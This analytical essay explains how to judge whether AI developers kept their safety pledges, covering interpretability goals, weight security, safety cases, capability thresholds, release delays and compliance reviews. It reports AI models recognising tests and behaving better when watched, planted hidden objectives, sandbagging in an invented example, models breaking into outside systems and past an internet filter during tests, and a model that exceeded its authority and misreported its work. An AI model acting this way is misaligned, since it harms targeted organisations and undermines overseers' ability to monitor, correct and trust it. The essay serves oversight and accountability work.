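In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal for interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He didn't promise a share of any resource, so progress has to be judged by results. The deadline is ambiguous by a year, because "by 2027" could mean by the start or the end of that year.

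Whether a method finds "most" problems depends on which problems are on the list. If the list contains nine harmless quirks and a plan to sabotage safety research, a method that finds only the quirks has found 90% of the problems. Evaluators should therefore write the list before the test and score the serious problems separately.

Anthropic has tried one suitable kind of test. In early 2025, its researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only prompt the model and read its responses, failed. Because the successful teams could search the training data as well as study the model's internals, their success doesn't show how much interpretability contributed.

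A fuller version might use 50 models, 40 with different planted problems and 10 without. One group of investigators would use interpretability, and a second group, with equal time, would use any other methods. Neither group would know which models had problems. If the first group found problems in 32 of the 40, its detection rate would be 80%, though with so few models the true rate could plausibly be from 65% to 90%. If the second group also found 32, interpretability might have added nothing.

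A method that detects problems "reliably" also has to raise few false alarms. Suppose one model in 20 has a serious problem, and a method detects 80% of the flawed models but raises an alarm for 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would correctly flag 40 and wrongly flag 95, so only about 30% of its alarms would be right. Engineers who learned this might start ignoring the alarms.

Interpretability has become part of ordinary safety work, but Amodei's standard is much higher. In April 2026, Anthropic described the interpretability work on its recent models as "limited", although it found the results reassuring. By October it was reporting interpretability findings in all its recent system cards. These findings show that the methods sometimes detect problems, but to show that they detect most problems, Anthropic would need to publish how often they miss problems that the investigators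 didn't know about in advance. Even then, planted problems may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally.

### When a model recognises the test

Much of the other evidence about alignment comes from putting a model in a situation where it could misbehave and watching what it does. This evidence is reliable only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. A model that recognizes tests could behave well in all of them and still be dangerous in use.

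Models can often tell when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured this with 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, which means that given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Later that year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated audit. It may have recognised tests more often without saying so. These models are now more than a year old, and more capable ones are probably better at this.

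Models seem to behave differently when they recognise a test. In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI reported that they had trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across their tests. But the training also made the model reason more often about being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this reasoning made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model thinks the situation is real.

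Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 test scenarios. With no failures in *n* independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below roughly 3 ÷ *n*, which is 0.3% here. If the model recognised 800 of the scenarios as tests and would have behaved well in those however it behaves elsewhere, only 200 are informative, and the limit rises to 1.5%. Even that limit may be too low, because the 200 it did not recognise were probably the ordinary-looking ones, and a real chance to do great damage may look more like a test than like ordinary use.

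Observing the model in real use helps, but Anthropic noted in its April report that a misaligned model could in principle decide it can't risk being caught and behave well for months after release. Anthropic thought this very unlikely for earlier models, partly because they weren't good enough at hiding things. That argument gets weaker as models get more capable, so anyone judging progress should check whether the developer has retested this ability for each new model.

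A developer can try to make tests more realistic or study the model's internals for signs that it recognises them. Training the model not to talk about being tested would be a mistake, because it would lower the measured rate of test recognition without necessarily improving the model's behaviour.

### Security against the strongest states

Security researchers have a related difficulty, because a company that has never detected a theft may have good defences or poor detection. It therefore makes sense to define security levels by the attacker each is meant to stop, as *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) does. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal groups, and levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop states.

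| Level | Attack it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | A routine operation by a leading state's cyber agency | 100 skilled people, a year and up to $10 million |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion |

Well before level 5, a company needs to keep the weights on a few closely watched systems, give few employees access to them, and guard against spies among its staff. To defend against the strongest attackers, RAND also recommended completely isolated networks, physical limits on how fast data can leave, and special hardware that lets people use a model without being able to copy it. Some of this hardware didn't exist yet in a form suitable for AI.

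Limiting outgoing data slows the theft of a model's weights, but it also limits how many customers the model can serve. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If only 10 kilobytes can leave each second, a thief needs more than six years to get the whole model out. But at about four bytes for each token (a short piece of text), the same limit allows only 2,500 tokens a second, enough for perhaps 500 customers at once at a comfortable reading speed. A company with millions of customers would have to let much more data out or find a way to distinguish text from stolen weights.

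Developers have better reasons to avoid promising a date for level 5 than for most goals. A company can't promise the help it would probably need from national security agencies. Attackers keep improving, so defences that would have met the standard in 2026 might fail it in 2028. Nobody can hire a thousand elite hackers for several years to test whether a company has succeeded. Painter described disagreement over how long a company can resist a state's attempts to break in, which suggests that promising protection for a limited period might be more realistic than promising permanent safety.

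A developer may also refuse to give any date for the less respectable reason that isolated networks would slow its researchers down. It can still promise the parts it controls. For example, it could promise to keep the weights on no more than five systems by March, install a physical data limit by September, and give an outside team $10 million and a year to break in. A successful break-in would prove that the company hadn't reached level 4, but a failed one wouldn't prove that it had, because a state can recruit spies and threaten people's families, which hired testers can't do.

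### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Frontier safety frameworks had mostly concerned finished models, but a model in training can also do damage, as OpenAI had learned in July when its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation.

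The guidelines cover three technical areas. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express) and Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial site) describe the evidence OpenAI wants in each.

| Area | Evidence | How it could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment training | Checks of the training data by AI and by people; repairs to tasks that reward cheating; a record of how often the model recognises tests, with limits that block progress | Reviewers may miss unfamiliar kinds of cheating, and a model may recognise tests silently |
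| Containment | Repeated attacks on the closed environments where models run; logs of model activity that nobody can alter | A model that is helping to test the defences may keep a weakness to itself |
| Monitoring | A system that catches nearly all known types of misbehaviour; an automatic pause if nobody answers a priority alert in time | A high score on known types reveals little about new ones |

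OpenAI also recommended not showing a model's step-by-step reasoning to automated graders. If a grader penalises a model for writing "I'll cheat here", the model may learn to cheat without writing it down, and the people monitoring it would lose one of their best sources of evidence.

According to Bu, a member of another team then looks for flaws in the safety case, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. The case next goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Internal overseers can read the case, and auditors must have enough access to check it. If someone finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company must start a plan to pause every affected run.

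These are good rules because they make the argument easier to defeat. Since a single veto is enough, the most worried reviewer decides, and the pause rule keeps the case provisional. The value of the dissenting report depends on how independent its author is, though. An employee who expects to join the training team next year may find only minor flaws. OpenAI could test the process by putting a serious error into a practice case every few months and recording how often the dissenter finds it.

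The guidelines apply to RL training, not to the use of finished models inside or outside the company, so their scope is narrower than the phrase "safety case" suggests. The trigger for writing a safety case also depends on judgment. In remarks reported in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman said that OpenAI writes safety cases before frontier RL runs that it expects to meaningfully improve a model's capabilities. A team that expected only a small gain might skip the safety case, even if the gain turned out to be large.

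By 18 November, OpenAI was requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also said that it couldn't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. This is an honest account of the state of the research and a reasonable basis for a safety case. The case would rest mainly on limits to what the model can reach, which are easier to check than the model's goals.

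Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed extending the idea to the whole industry at the end of November. As People Matters reports in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, each developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. To decide when a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI suggested using perplexity together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

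perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If it gave two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely options each time. Lower is better.

Using perplexity as a shared measure would make thresholds harder to reword after the fact, but the measure has problems. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without crossing the threshold. OpenAI published its own models' scores but calculated them on internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. It would help if an independent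 body kept a secret set of texts and scored every company's models on it.

### An evidence sheet for an invented pledge

Larkfield, an invented developer, makes this pledge in July 2026: "By 30 June 2028, we will be able to detect when our models deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities. We will give this research 5% of our compute." It also publishes a test, which requires the method to flag at least 90% of models that Larkfield has trained to underperform and no more than 5% of models that do not deliberately underperform. A grader fills in this sheet in July 2028.

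| Evidence | Larkfield's claim | What the grader finds | Judgment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resources | 5.2% of compute | 3.1% without the monitoring of customers' chats | Real effort, but less than promised |
| Publications | Nine papers | Seven use models far weaker than Larkfield's best | Some progress on easier cases |
| Negative results | It dropped its first method after eight months | Internal records show that staff moved to a new method the same week | Good sign of honest work |
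| Test fixed beforehand | It caught 51 of 60 underperforming models (85%) and wrongly accused 2 of 60 honest ones (3%) | One attempt, on models the researchers hadn't seen | Narrow miss |
| Outside replication | "Independent experts confirmed our results" | A university team trained 40 new models of each kind; the method caught 28 (70%) and wrongly accused 4 (10%) | Works less well on unfamiliar models |
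| Safety case under attack | The method makes it safe to rely on capability tests | Attackers trained 30 models to evade the method, and it caught 6 (20%) | The case fails |

Larkfield broke its promise on compute, which it could have kept no matter how hard the science was. It also missed the detection target, but the abandoned method and the single honest attempt at the test make bad faith unlikely. The method is a real improvement over having none. A grader who stopped after the fourth row would have thought Larkfield was almost finished.

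The last row matters most for the next release, because a model that deliberately underperforms may also be good at evading detection. Larkfield can reasonably ask for another year if it makes up the missing compute and adopts the attackers' models as its new test. Until it passes that test, Larkfield shouldn't treat a low score on a dangerous-capability test as proof that a model is safe. It should apply the safeguards for the next threshold, or not release the model if it doesn't have them.

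## How to check what a developer did when the condition was met

A conditional pledge costs a developer almost nothing until a model meets the condition. Then the developer may have to spend money, hold back a product or let a rival get ahead, and outsiders can compare what it does with what it wrote. They should check events in this order:

1. Did the developer measure the capability in time?
2. Did it declare that the model had crossed the threshold, or explain how it had ruled this out?
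3. Were the safeguards ready when the model needed them?
4. Did the developer delay anything, and for how long?
5. Had it changed the text shortly before?

The order of the steps matters because a failure at one step can hide a failure at the next. A company that doesn't test a model has no result to declare, and without a declaration it has no reason to delay.

Judging whether a developer tested a model in time requires a rule for when tests are due. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to assess a model fully if it was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. Anthropic would "ideally" finish the tests and decide within about a month, but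 this was not a firm deadline, so an outsider would struggle to prove that it was late.

A punctual test can also miss the capability. In its October 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. If a model succeeds 20% of the time on a single try, the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is

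1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

An attacker can try ten times, so a tester who tries once may badly underestimate the danger. Anthropic thought these gaps posed minimal risk.

### ASL-3: a cautious decision and a late change

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it activated the safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer rule out this ability as clearly as it had for earlier models, though it hadn't established that Opus 4 had it. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

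Version 2.2 required Anthropic to show that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold or, if it couldn't, to act as though the model had crossed it. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated a long period in which it could neither demonstrate that models were close to a threshold nor rule it out. The rule matters because a developer that had to act only on proof could keep releasing models while the evidence stayed unclear, and would have little reason to make it clearer.

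The policy also required Anthropic to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic might, for example, block certain answers, hand dangerous subjects to a weaker model or keep the weights on an isolated network, but any temporary measure had to give the same level of assurance as the missing standard. If no temporary measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It also couldn't train equally capable models until the security standard was in place.

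Activating the safeguards on release day means they were ready when customers got access, but it doesn't show that the weights, which existed earlier, were protected before then. If Anthropic concluded on 1 May that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold, it held the weights for three weeks before activating the safeguards on 22 May. Anyone judging compliance should ask when Anthropic reached that conclusion and what security measures were in force between then and 22 May.

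This case looks worst on the fifth check. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May, eight days before the activation, and it narrowed the range of people ASL-3 security had to protect against. The earlier text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excluded every "sophisticated" insider, a term it defined by access rather than skill, covering anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

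Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 300 can request such access. The old wording required the company to protect the weights against nearly all its employees, but the new wording requires protection only against the 700 who were already least able to steal them. In October 2024, Anthropic described plans it called non-binding to replace standing access to the weights with temporary access that more than one person must approve. That would make theft harder, but the standard still wouldn't require protection against anyone who could request temporary access.

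Anthropic called the change a minor revision. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised it within days of the activation. By Greenblatt's summary, Anthropic reasoned that theft of the weights adds little to the risk of amateurs building weapons, and that the risks from a model that can automate junior research work don't depend on theft. He disagreed with both points, arguing that a thief might take a valuable model for another reason and then spread it, and that a careless developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own research. He also suspected that the new exclusion might cover a large share of the technical staff.

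Anthropic's reasoning is plausible for amateurs, who would probably find it easier to jailbreak a model than to steal one. But Greenblatt also pointed out that criminal hackers, whom the standard still covered, often break in by taking over an employee's account, which gives them that employee's access. If the company's defences can't stop the employee, they may not stop a hacker using the account.

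On 31 March, Anthropic also dropped its commitment to define the next level's tests in advance. It released its first model with ASL-3 safeguards 52 days later.

A judge can reasonably find that Anthropic made its declaration early and acted while still in doubt, at some disadvantage to itself. On security, the judge should record one result under the text in force on 22 May and another under the text in force on 13 May. Anthropic may well have met the old standard too, but outsiders cannot tell, because the company changed that standard eight days before the activation without saying whether it could have met it.

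### Research automation: the same doubt, a different decision

Less than nine months later, Anthropic had similar doubts about a different threshold and made the opposite decision. Under version 2.2, it could rule out the research-automation thresholds by showing that a model couldn't do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that could do them had to be tested for the full threshold, the ability to replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. That is much harder to test because a researcher's job isn't a list of separate tasks.

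On 10 February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, though it admitted that its assessments had become more subjective. The finding may have been right, but the policy put the burden of proof on Anthropic, and a subjective assessment by its own staff is a weak way to meet that burden. In May 2025, Anthropic had treated a similar doubt as a reason to act.

Treating Opus 4.6 as though it had crossed the threshold would also have required fairly little extra work. ASL-3 security was already in place, so the main new duty would have been to write the affirmative case about a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic may have believed its finding, or it may have disliked announcing that a model could replace its junior researchers. The decision was a poor test of whether the company would make a large sacrifice, because neither answer would have stopped the release.

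The sabotage report that Anthropic published the same day is better evidence that it took the risk seriously, though it wasn't a full substitute for the affirmative case. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised such a report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. An outsider can check that condition much more easily than one about a hypothetical employee, because it refers to a model that exists.

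Anthropic most recently determined, on 10 November 2026, that it had met the reworded threshold, partly because of what it expected of future models. A careful developer should declare this before the models exist, because that leaves time to prepare. METR had already thought it plausible that the July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, so a stricter judge might have wanted a response sooner. The declaration alone didn't require a delay, since the current policy requires one only when certain conditions about rivals are met.

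### OpenAI and Astra: what "Critical" required

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reached "High" capability needed adequate safeguards before release. A model that reached "Critical", the highest level, also needed them during development, and OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model counted as Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

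In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, and its release led to a legal complaint. GPT-6 Astra reached the next level about seven months later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and news reports from the time give the following dates.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| 7 August | Said it couldn't rule out that Astra would reach Critical, and paused internal work on it that didn't meet stronger controls |
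| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in RL aimed at deployment, with its largest planned RL run still on hold |
| 28 August | Started the largest run |
| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical in cybersecurity |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations |
| By 25 September | Paused training and tool use for its most capable models, after an agent got past an internet filter |
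| 28 September | News reports that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |

OpenAI did well on the second check. It warned the public 25 days before the formal declaration and tightened its controls while it was still unsure. It also gave up valuable time by leaving its largest run idle for weeks.

It is less clear that OpenAI met the duty to halt. The framework referred to "further development", but OpenAI paused only some of its work. It then started its largest run four days before it declared Astra Critical. If it had specified its Critical safeguards by 28 August and had them working, it could restart without breaking the rule. Otherwise, it resumed frontier training while strongly suspecting that the duty to halt applied, and the rule allowed this only because OpenAI hadn't yet made the declaration. The date on which OpenAI adopted its Critical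 standard would do much to settle the question.

Anyone judging compliance also has to establish which version of the rules was in force. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after its agents broke into Hugging Face. A company should learn from such an incident, and the new rules may be better, but any change to the duty to halt between 7 August and 1 September would need the same scrutiny as Anthropic's footnote.

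OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. This reduces the risk that a customer will use Astra for an attack. It does much less to prevent theft of the weights or an attack by a model during OpenAI's own tests, like the one in July. The framework requires safeguards during development for this reason, so anyone judging compliance shouldn't accept a restricted release as a substitute for them.

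### A model that OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI gave up a planned October release when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns that OpenAI's researchers raised.

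Exceeding authority isn't one of the capabilities that define a Critical model, so the framework's thresholds don't obviously explain OpenAI's decision to hold the model back. The decision is therefore better evidence of OpenAI's judgment than of its compliance. OpenAI did give something up, but it had commercial as well as safety reasons to do so. Businesses don't want an agent that ignores its instructions and then misreports what it did, so OpenAI might have made the same decision even if it cared only about sales.

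The replacement arrived 50 days after the news of the shelving. Both GPT-6.2 models rank as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra is also OpenAI's first public model to rank as High in self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. In response, OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters, and it sold both models to ordinary subscribers and through its API. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI had recently resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access.

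Fifty days might be enough to fix the fault or only enough to make it rarer in tests. Readers can check whether OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) gives scores for both GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tests of authorised behaviour. If, for example, GPT-6.1 exceeded its authority in 8% of trials and GPT-6.2 does so in 1%, the delay allowed a large improvement. Without the GPT-6.1 score, nobody outside OpenAI can judge how much of an improvement the 1% represents.

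### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

Amodei's essay of 30 November described several delays, which news reports did not fully distinguish. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a delay in starting to train a model as a pause in its release. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) also describes the six-week delay as a delay in release, but quotes the passages that distinguish the measures.

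| What Anthropic delayed | What Amodei said | What a judge still needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early training of its next model | Moved from November to January, by at least six weeks | The earlier schedule |
| General release of new frontier models | Paused until the misuse classifiers improve | Which models, and what standard |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | Limited during further testing and work on monitoring | Start and end dates |
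| Use of new models to help build their successors | A wait of 14 days, as a trial | The event that starts the 14 days |

Dates are especially important for checking the pause in general releases because Anthropic had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable, according to Scripps News.

### Whether anything required the training delay

Amodei called these actions "voluntary and unilateral" and hoped to formalise them over time. The policy's text supports that description of the training delay. It would have required Anthropic to wait if the company had a clear lead and lacked a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is hard to reconcile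 with a clear lead.

Anthropic might also have had to wait to match its rivals' caution, but only if there was strong evidence that every relevant rival was careful. Amodei doesn't seem to think they all were. Mowshowitz quotes him warning against trusting self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". Since April the policy has also stated that Anthropic may pause development even when the policy doesn't require it.

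The answer might have been different under the older version 2.2, which required Anthropic to pause training on any model at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, if that security wasn't in place. The new delay is also mainly about security and alignment, but Anthropic set the higher standard itself and can decide when it has met that standard.

The pause in general releases is closer than the training delay to something Anthropic promised in writing. Anthropic has promised to maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections, and Amodei said that its misuse classifiers weren't yet at the standard that more capable models need. Releasing such a model might have weakened Anthropic's overall protection and so broken the promise. Someone judging compliance could therefore count this pause, but not the training delay, as possible evidence of it.

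### What the delay cost, and how to verify it

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors evidently didn't expect the delay to do much harm, or they liked something else in the news that day. The rise weakens the argument that Anthropic must be sincere because it accepted a large loss, though it doesn't make the delay worthless.

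The staff transfers are better evidence that Anthropic gave something up. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that the company built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how severe the issues were. If most were outdated software on unimportant machines, the work was routine. But if a few would have let a criminal group access the model weights, outsiders should ask whether Anthropic had met its ASL-3 security standard before it found them.

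One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished the early training of some models and planned to spend the next weeks on their later training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. That offers some protection, but documents would be better evidence. Someone with access could check a training schedule from before the decision and see what the reserved computers did during the six weeks. If Anthropic simply moved other frontier training onto those computers, it delayed one model without slowing down much overall.

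January will be a better test than November was. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. The company could make this promise much firmer by publishing, before January, a list of what it must finish, including some items it might fail. Readers will learn little if it starts training on time and only then explains why its progress was good enough.

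The 14-day wait also needs a written rule for when it begins. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* contrasts the wait with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended in the same essay. If a new generation of models takes 180 days to build, a 14-day wait adds at most 8% to the cycle, while 90 days could add 50%. Anthropic's reason for starting small is that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately working on the next one. But if the 14 days start at the end of training and researchers can use partly trained versions before then, the wait may hardly slow them down.

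### Warning signs without a promised response

Some critics think these checks start too late. A developer writing an if-then commitment in 2020 might well have promised to pause if an AI system appeared to deceive people or only pretended to share their aims. Models have since done things that look like both, and development continued. These critics want companies to act as though they had made such promises, and to pause until safety researchers agree on what to do.

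The events of 2026 support this objection. KTVU reported that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all broke into other organisations' systems during tests. In 2020, most people would probably have expected a company to stop for a long time after that. Some companies responded. Anthropic reported in August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. These pauses lasted weeks or had no published length, and the companies decided on them after the incidents.

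A judge shouldn't record a passed warning sign as a breach if the company never promised to act on it, because that would mean choosing the company's promises in hindsight. Not every early alarm justified a long pause. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months because it feared that people would use the model to produce convincing fake text, and many researchers thought even then that OpenAI was being too cautious. A model may also appear deceptive because an experimenter gave it an unusual reason to deceive.

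A break-in by a model can still reveal a gap in a developer's framework. Frontier frameworks mostly attach duties to what a model can do, so a break-in may not trigger any. A developer can fill the gap by adding conditions about behaviour. For instance, it could promise to stop all tests with internet access within a day if a model enters an outside system without permission, and not to resume them until an independent reviewer has found the cause. It would also have to promise to look for such incidents and report them quickly. The break-ins by Google's models happened in May, and Google disclosed them in September after The Wall Street Journal asked.

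## Who reviews compliance and how it is scored

Any verdict on compliance is limited by what the reviewer could see. It also matters who picked the reviewer, who pays them, and whether the developer must act on a bad finding.

| Reviewer | What it can see | Who chooses and pays it | What follows from a bad finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's own staff | Nearly everything | The developer | Whatever management decides |
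| Outside reviewer of a risk report | The unpublished report, sometimes internal data | The developer chooses; some reviewers take no fee | A public disagreement, perhaps a corrected report |
| Evaluators embedded in the company | Internal systems, documents and staff | The developer chooses; payment varies | A public finding, minus any redactions |
| Outside graders | What the developer has published | They choose themselves; donors or universities usually pay | A low score |

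None of these reviewers can stop a release. Some laws now require audits, but the reviewers in the table depend on the developer's consent or on public documents.

### Admitting a breach and changing the rule

When Anthropic replaced its first Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it listed four ways it had fallen short of that policy and explained what it was doing about each.

| Shortfall | Response | Would the same conduct break the new rule? |
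| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluations finished three days after the three-month limit | Limit extended to six months | No |
| New tests of autonomy replaced the ones named in the policy, without an update to the policy | Policy no longer prescribes the tests | No |
| Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities | Anthropic began tracking such gaps | Probably |
| Tests in one domain weren't designed to establish a sixfold safety buffer | Fixed buffer replaced by informal estimates | No |

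In three of the four cases, Anthropic changed the rule so that its earlier conduct would now comply. That looks bad, but a company can also discover through a breach that a rule is poor. A useful test of each change is whether the new rule guards against the same danger at least as well as the old one.

The change of tests is easy to justify, because sticking to a worse test doesn't make anyone safer. Anthropic wanted to know whether a model could do tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and it thought the new tests measured this better than the placeholders in the policy.

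Anthropic used to run its full tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and the tests were meant to flag a model while it was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. With that buffer, a model that narrowly avoided being flagged would face its next test at four times the compute, still a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4) below the dangerous level. Without it, a model can pass one test and cross the threshold before the next. Anthropic said the science wasn't good enough to predict the buffer with confidence. That is a fair reason to distrust the figure of six, but it doesn't justify having no margin, and Anthropic could have compensated by testing more often.

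Anthropic reasonably complained that the old schedule rushed its teams, but a two-week grace period would have covered a three-day delay. Instead, the company doubled the maximum interval from three months to six. At the recent pace, the length of tasks that AI can do doubles about every four months, so it grows by a factor of 1.7 in three months and 2.8 in six. Anthropic weakened its commitments on these two points.

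The company still deserves credit for the list, because outsiders would have struggled to discover that some tests omitted basic techniques. If graders punish a company for every admission, it will make fewer of them. A grader could record the old breach and the new rule separately, and mark the company down for the new rule only if it protects less than the old one.

Staff can also report suspected breaches, anonymously if they like. Under the current policy, Anthropic updates its board on these reports every quarter, whether or not it has substantiated them. It must promptly tell the board about a substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk, but telling the public is optional (the policy's word is "may"). So outsiders can't assume there were no breaches just because none were announced. Publishing the number of reports each year, and how many proved correct, would be a small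 burden for the company.

Anthropic made a more serious admission in a document from August 2026. Its classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons hadn't run on contractors' chats for eleven months, from May 2025, when it first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious disclosure in the document. If even one in ten million of those 133 million chats had been a real attempt to get help with a weapon, there would have been about 13 such attempts.

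It isn't obvious whether this broke the policy. Since 2024, Anthropic had allowed itself to use access controls and monitoring instead of the full general-access safeguards for "sufficiently trusted users". A judge would need to know whether Anthropic had vetted the contractors to that standard and whether anyone was monitoring their chats. It would also help to compare the disclosure with how Anthropic described the filters in its February Risk Report, published while they were still off.

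### What a Risk Report has to contain

Anthropic disclosed the contractor lapse in a Risk Report, which must discuss noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous report. Each report must also cover the evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify that risk. It must include some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and revisit decisions made between reports to start using such models. Covering internal models matters because a company can use a model extensively without ever selling it.

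The facts in a report can be up to 30 days old at publication. The August report came out on 14 August and described the situation on 15 July. Anthropic must acknowledge each redaction and aims to give a brief reason for it.

Employees are a partial check on the redactions. They can compare the public report with a fuller version and complain if the redactions keep the public from judging the company's conclusions. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises that version to at least 200 employees and a "minimally redacted" one to the rest. A growing company has good security reasons for this change, but fewer people can now spot a misleading redaction.

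Anthropic has to get a full external review only if the report both covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that a reader couldn't meaningfully assess its conclusions. Anthropic alone decides whether a model is highly capable. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the redactions are that heavy. The Trust can also request a review when neither condition holds. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust hadn't done so for the August report, and that he would at least ask for a review next time.

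The rules for a compulsory review are fairly strong. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, or a family member, partner or housemate there, and the Trust must approve them. They receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, with only legally required redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish comments within 30 days. They must keep secrets such as a model's architecture but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them. However, Anthropic doesn't have to change anything if they disagree.

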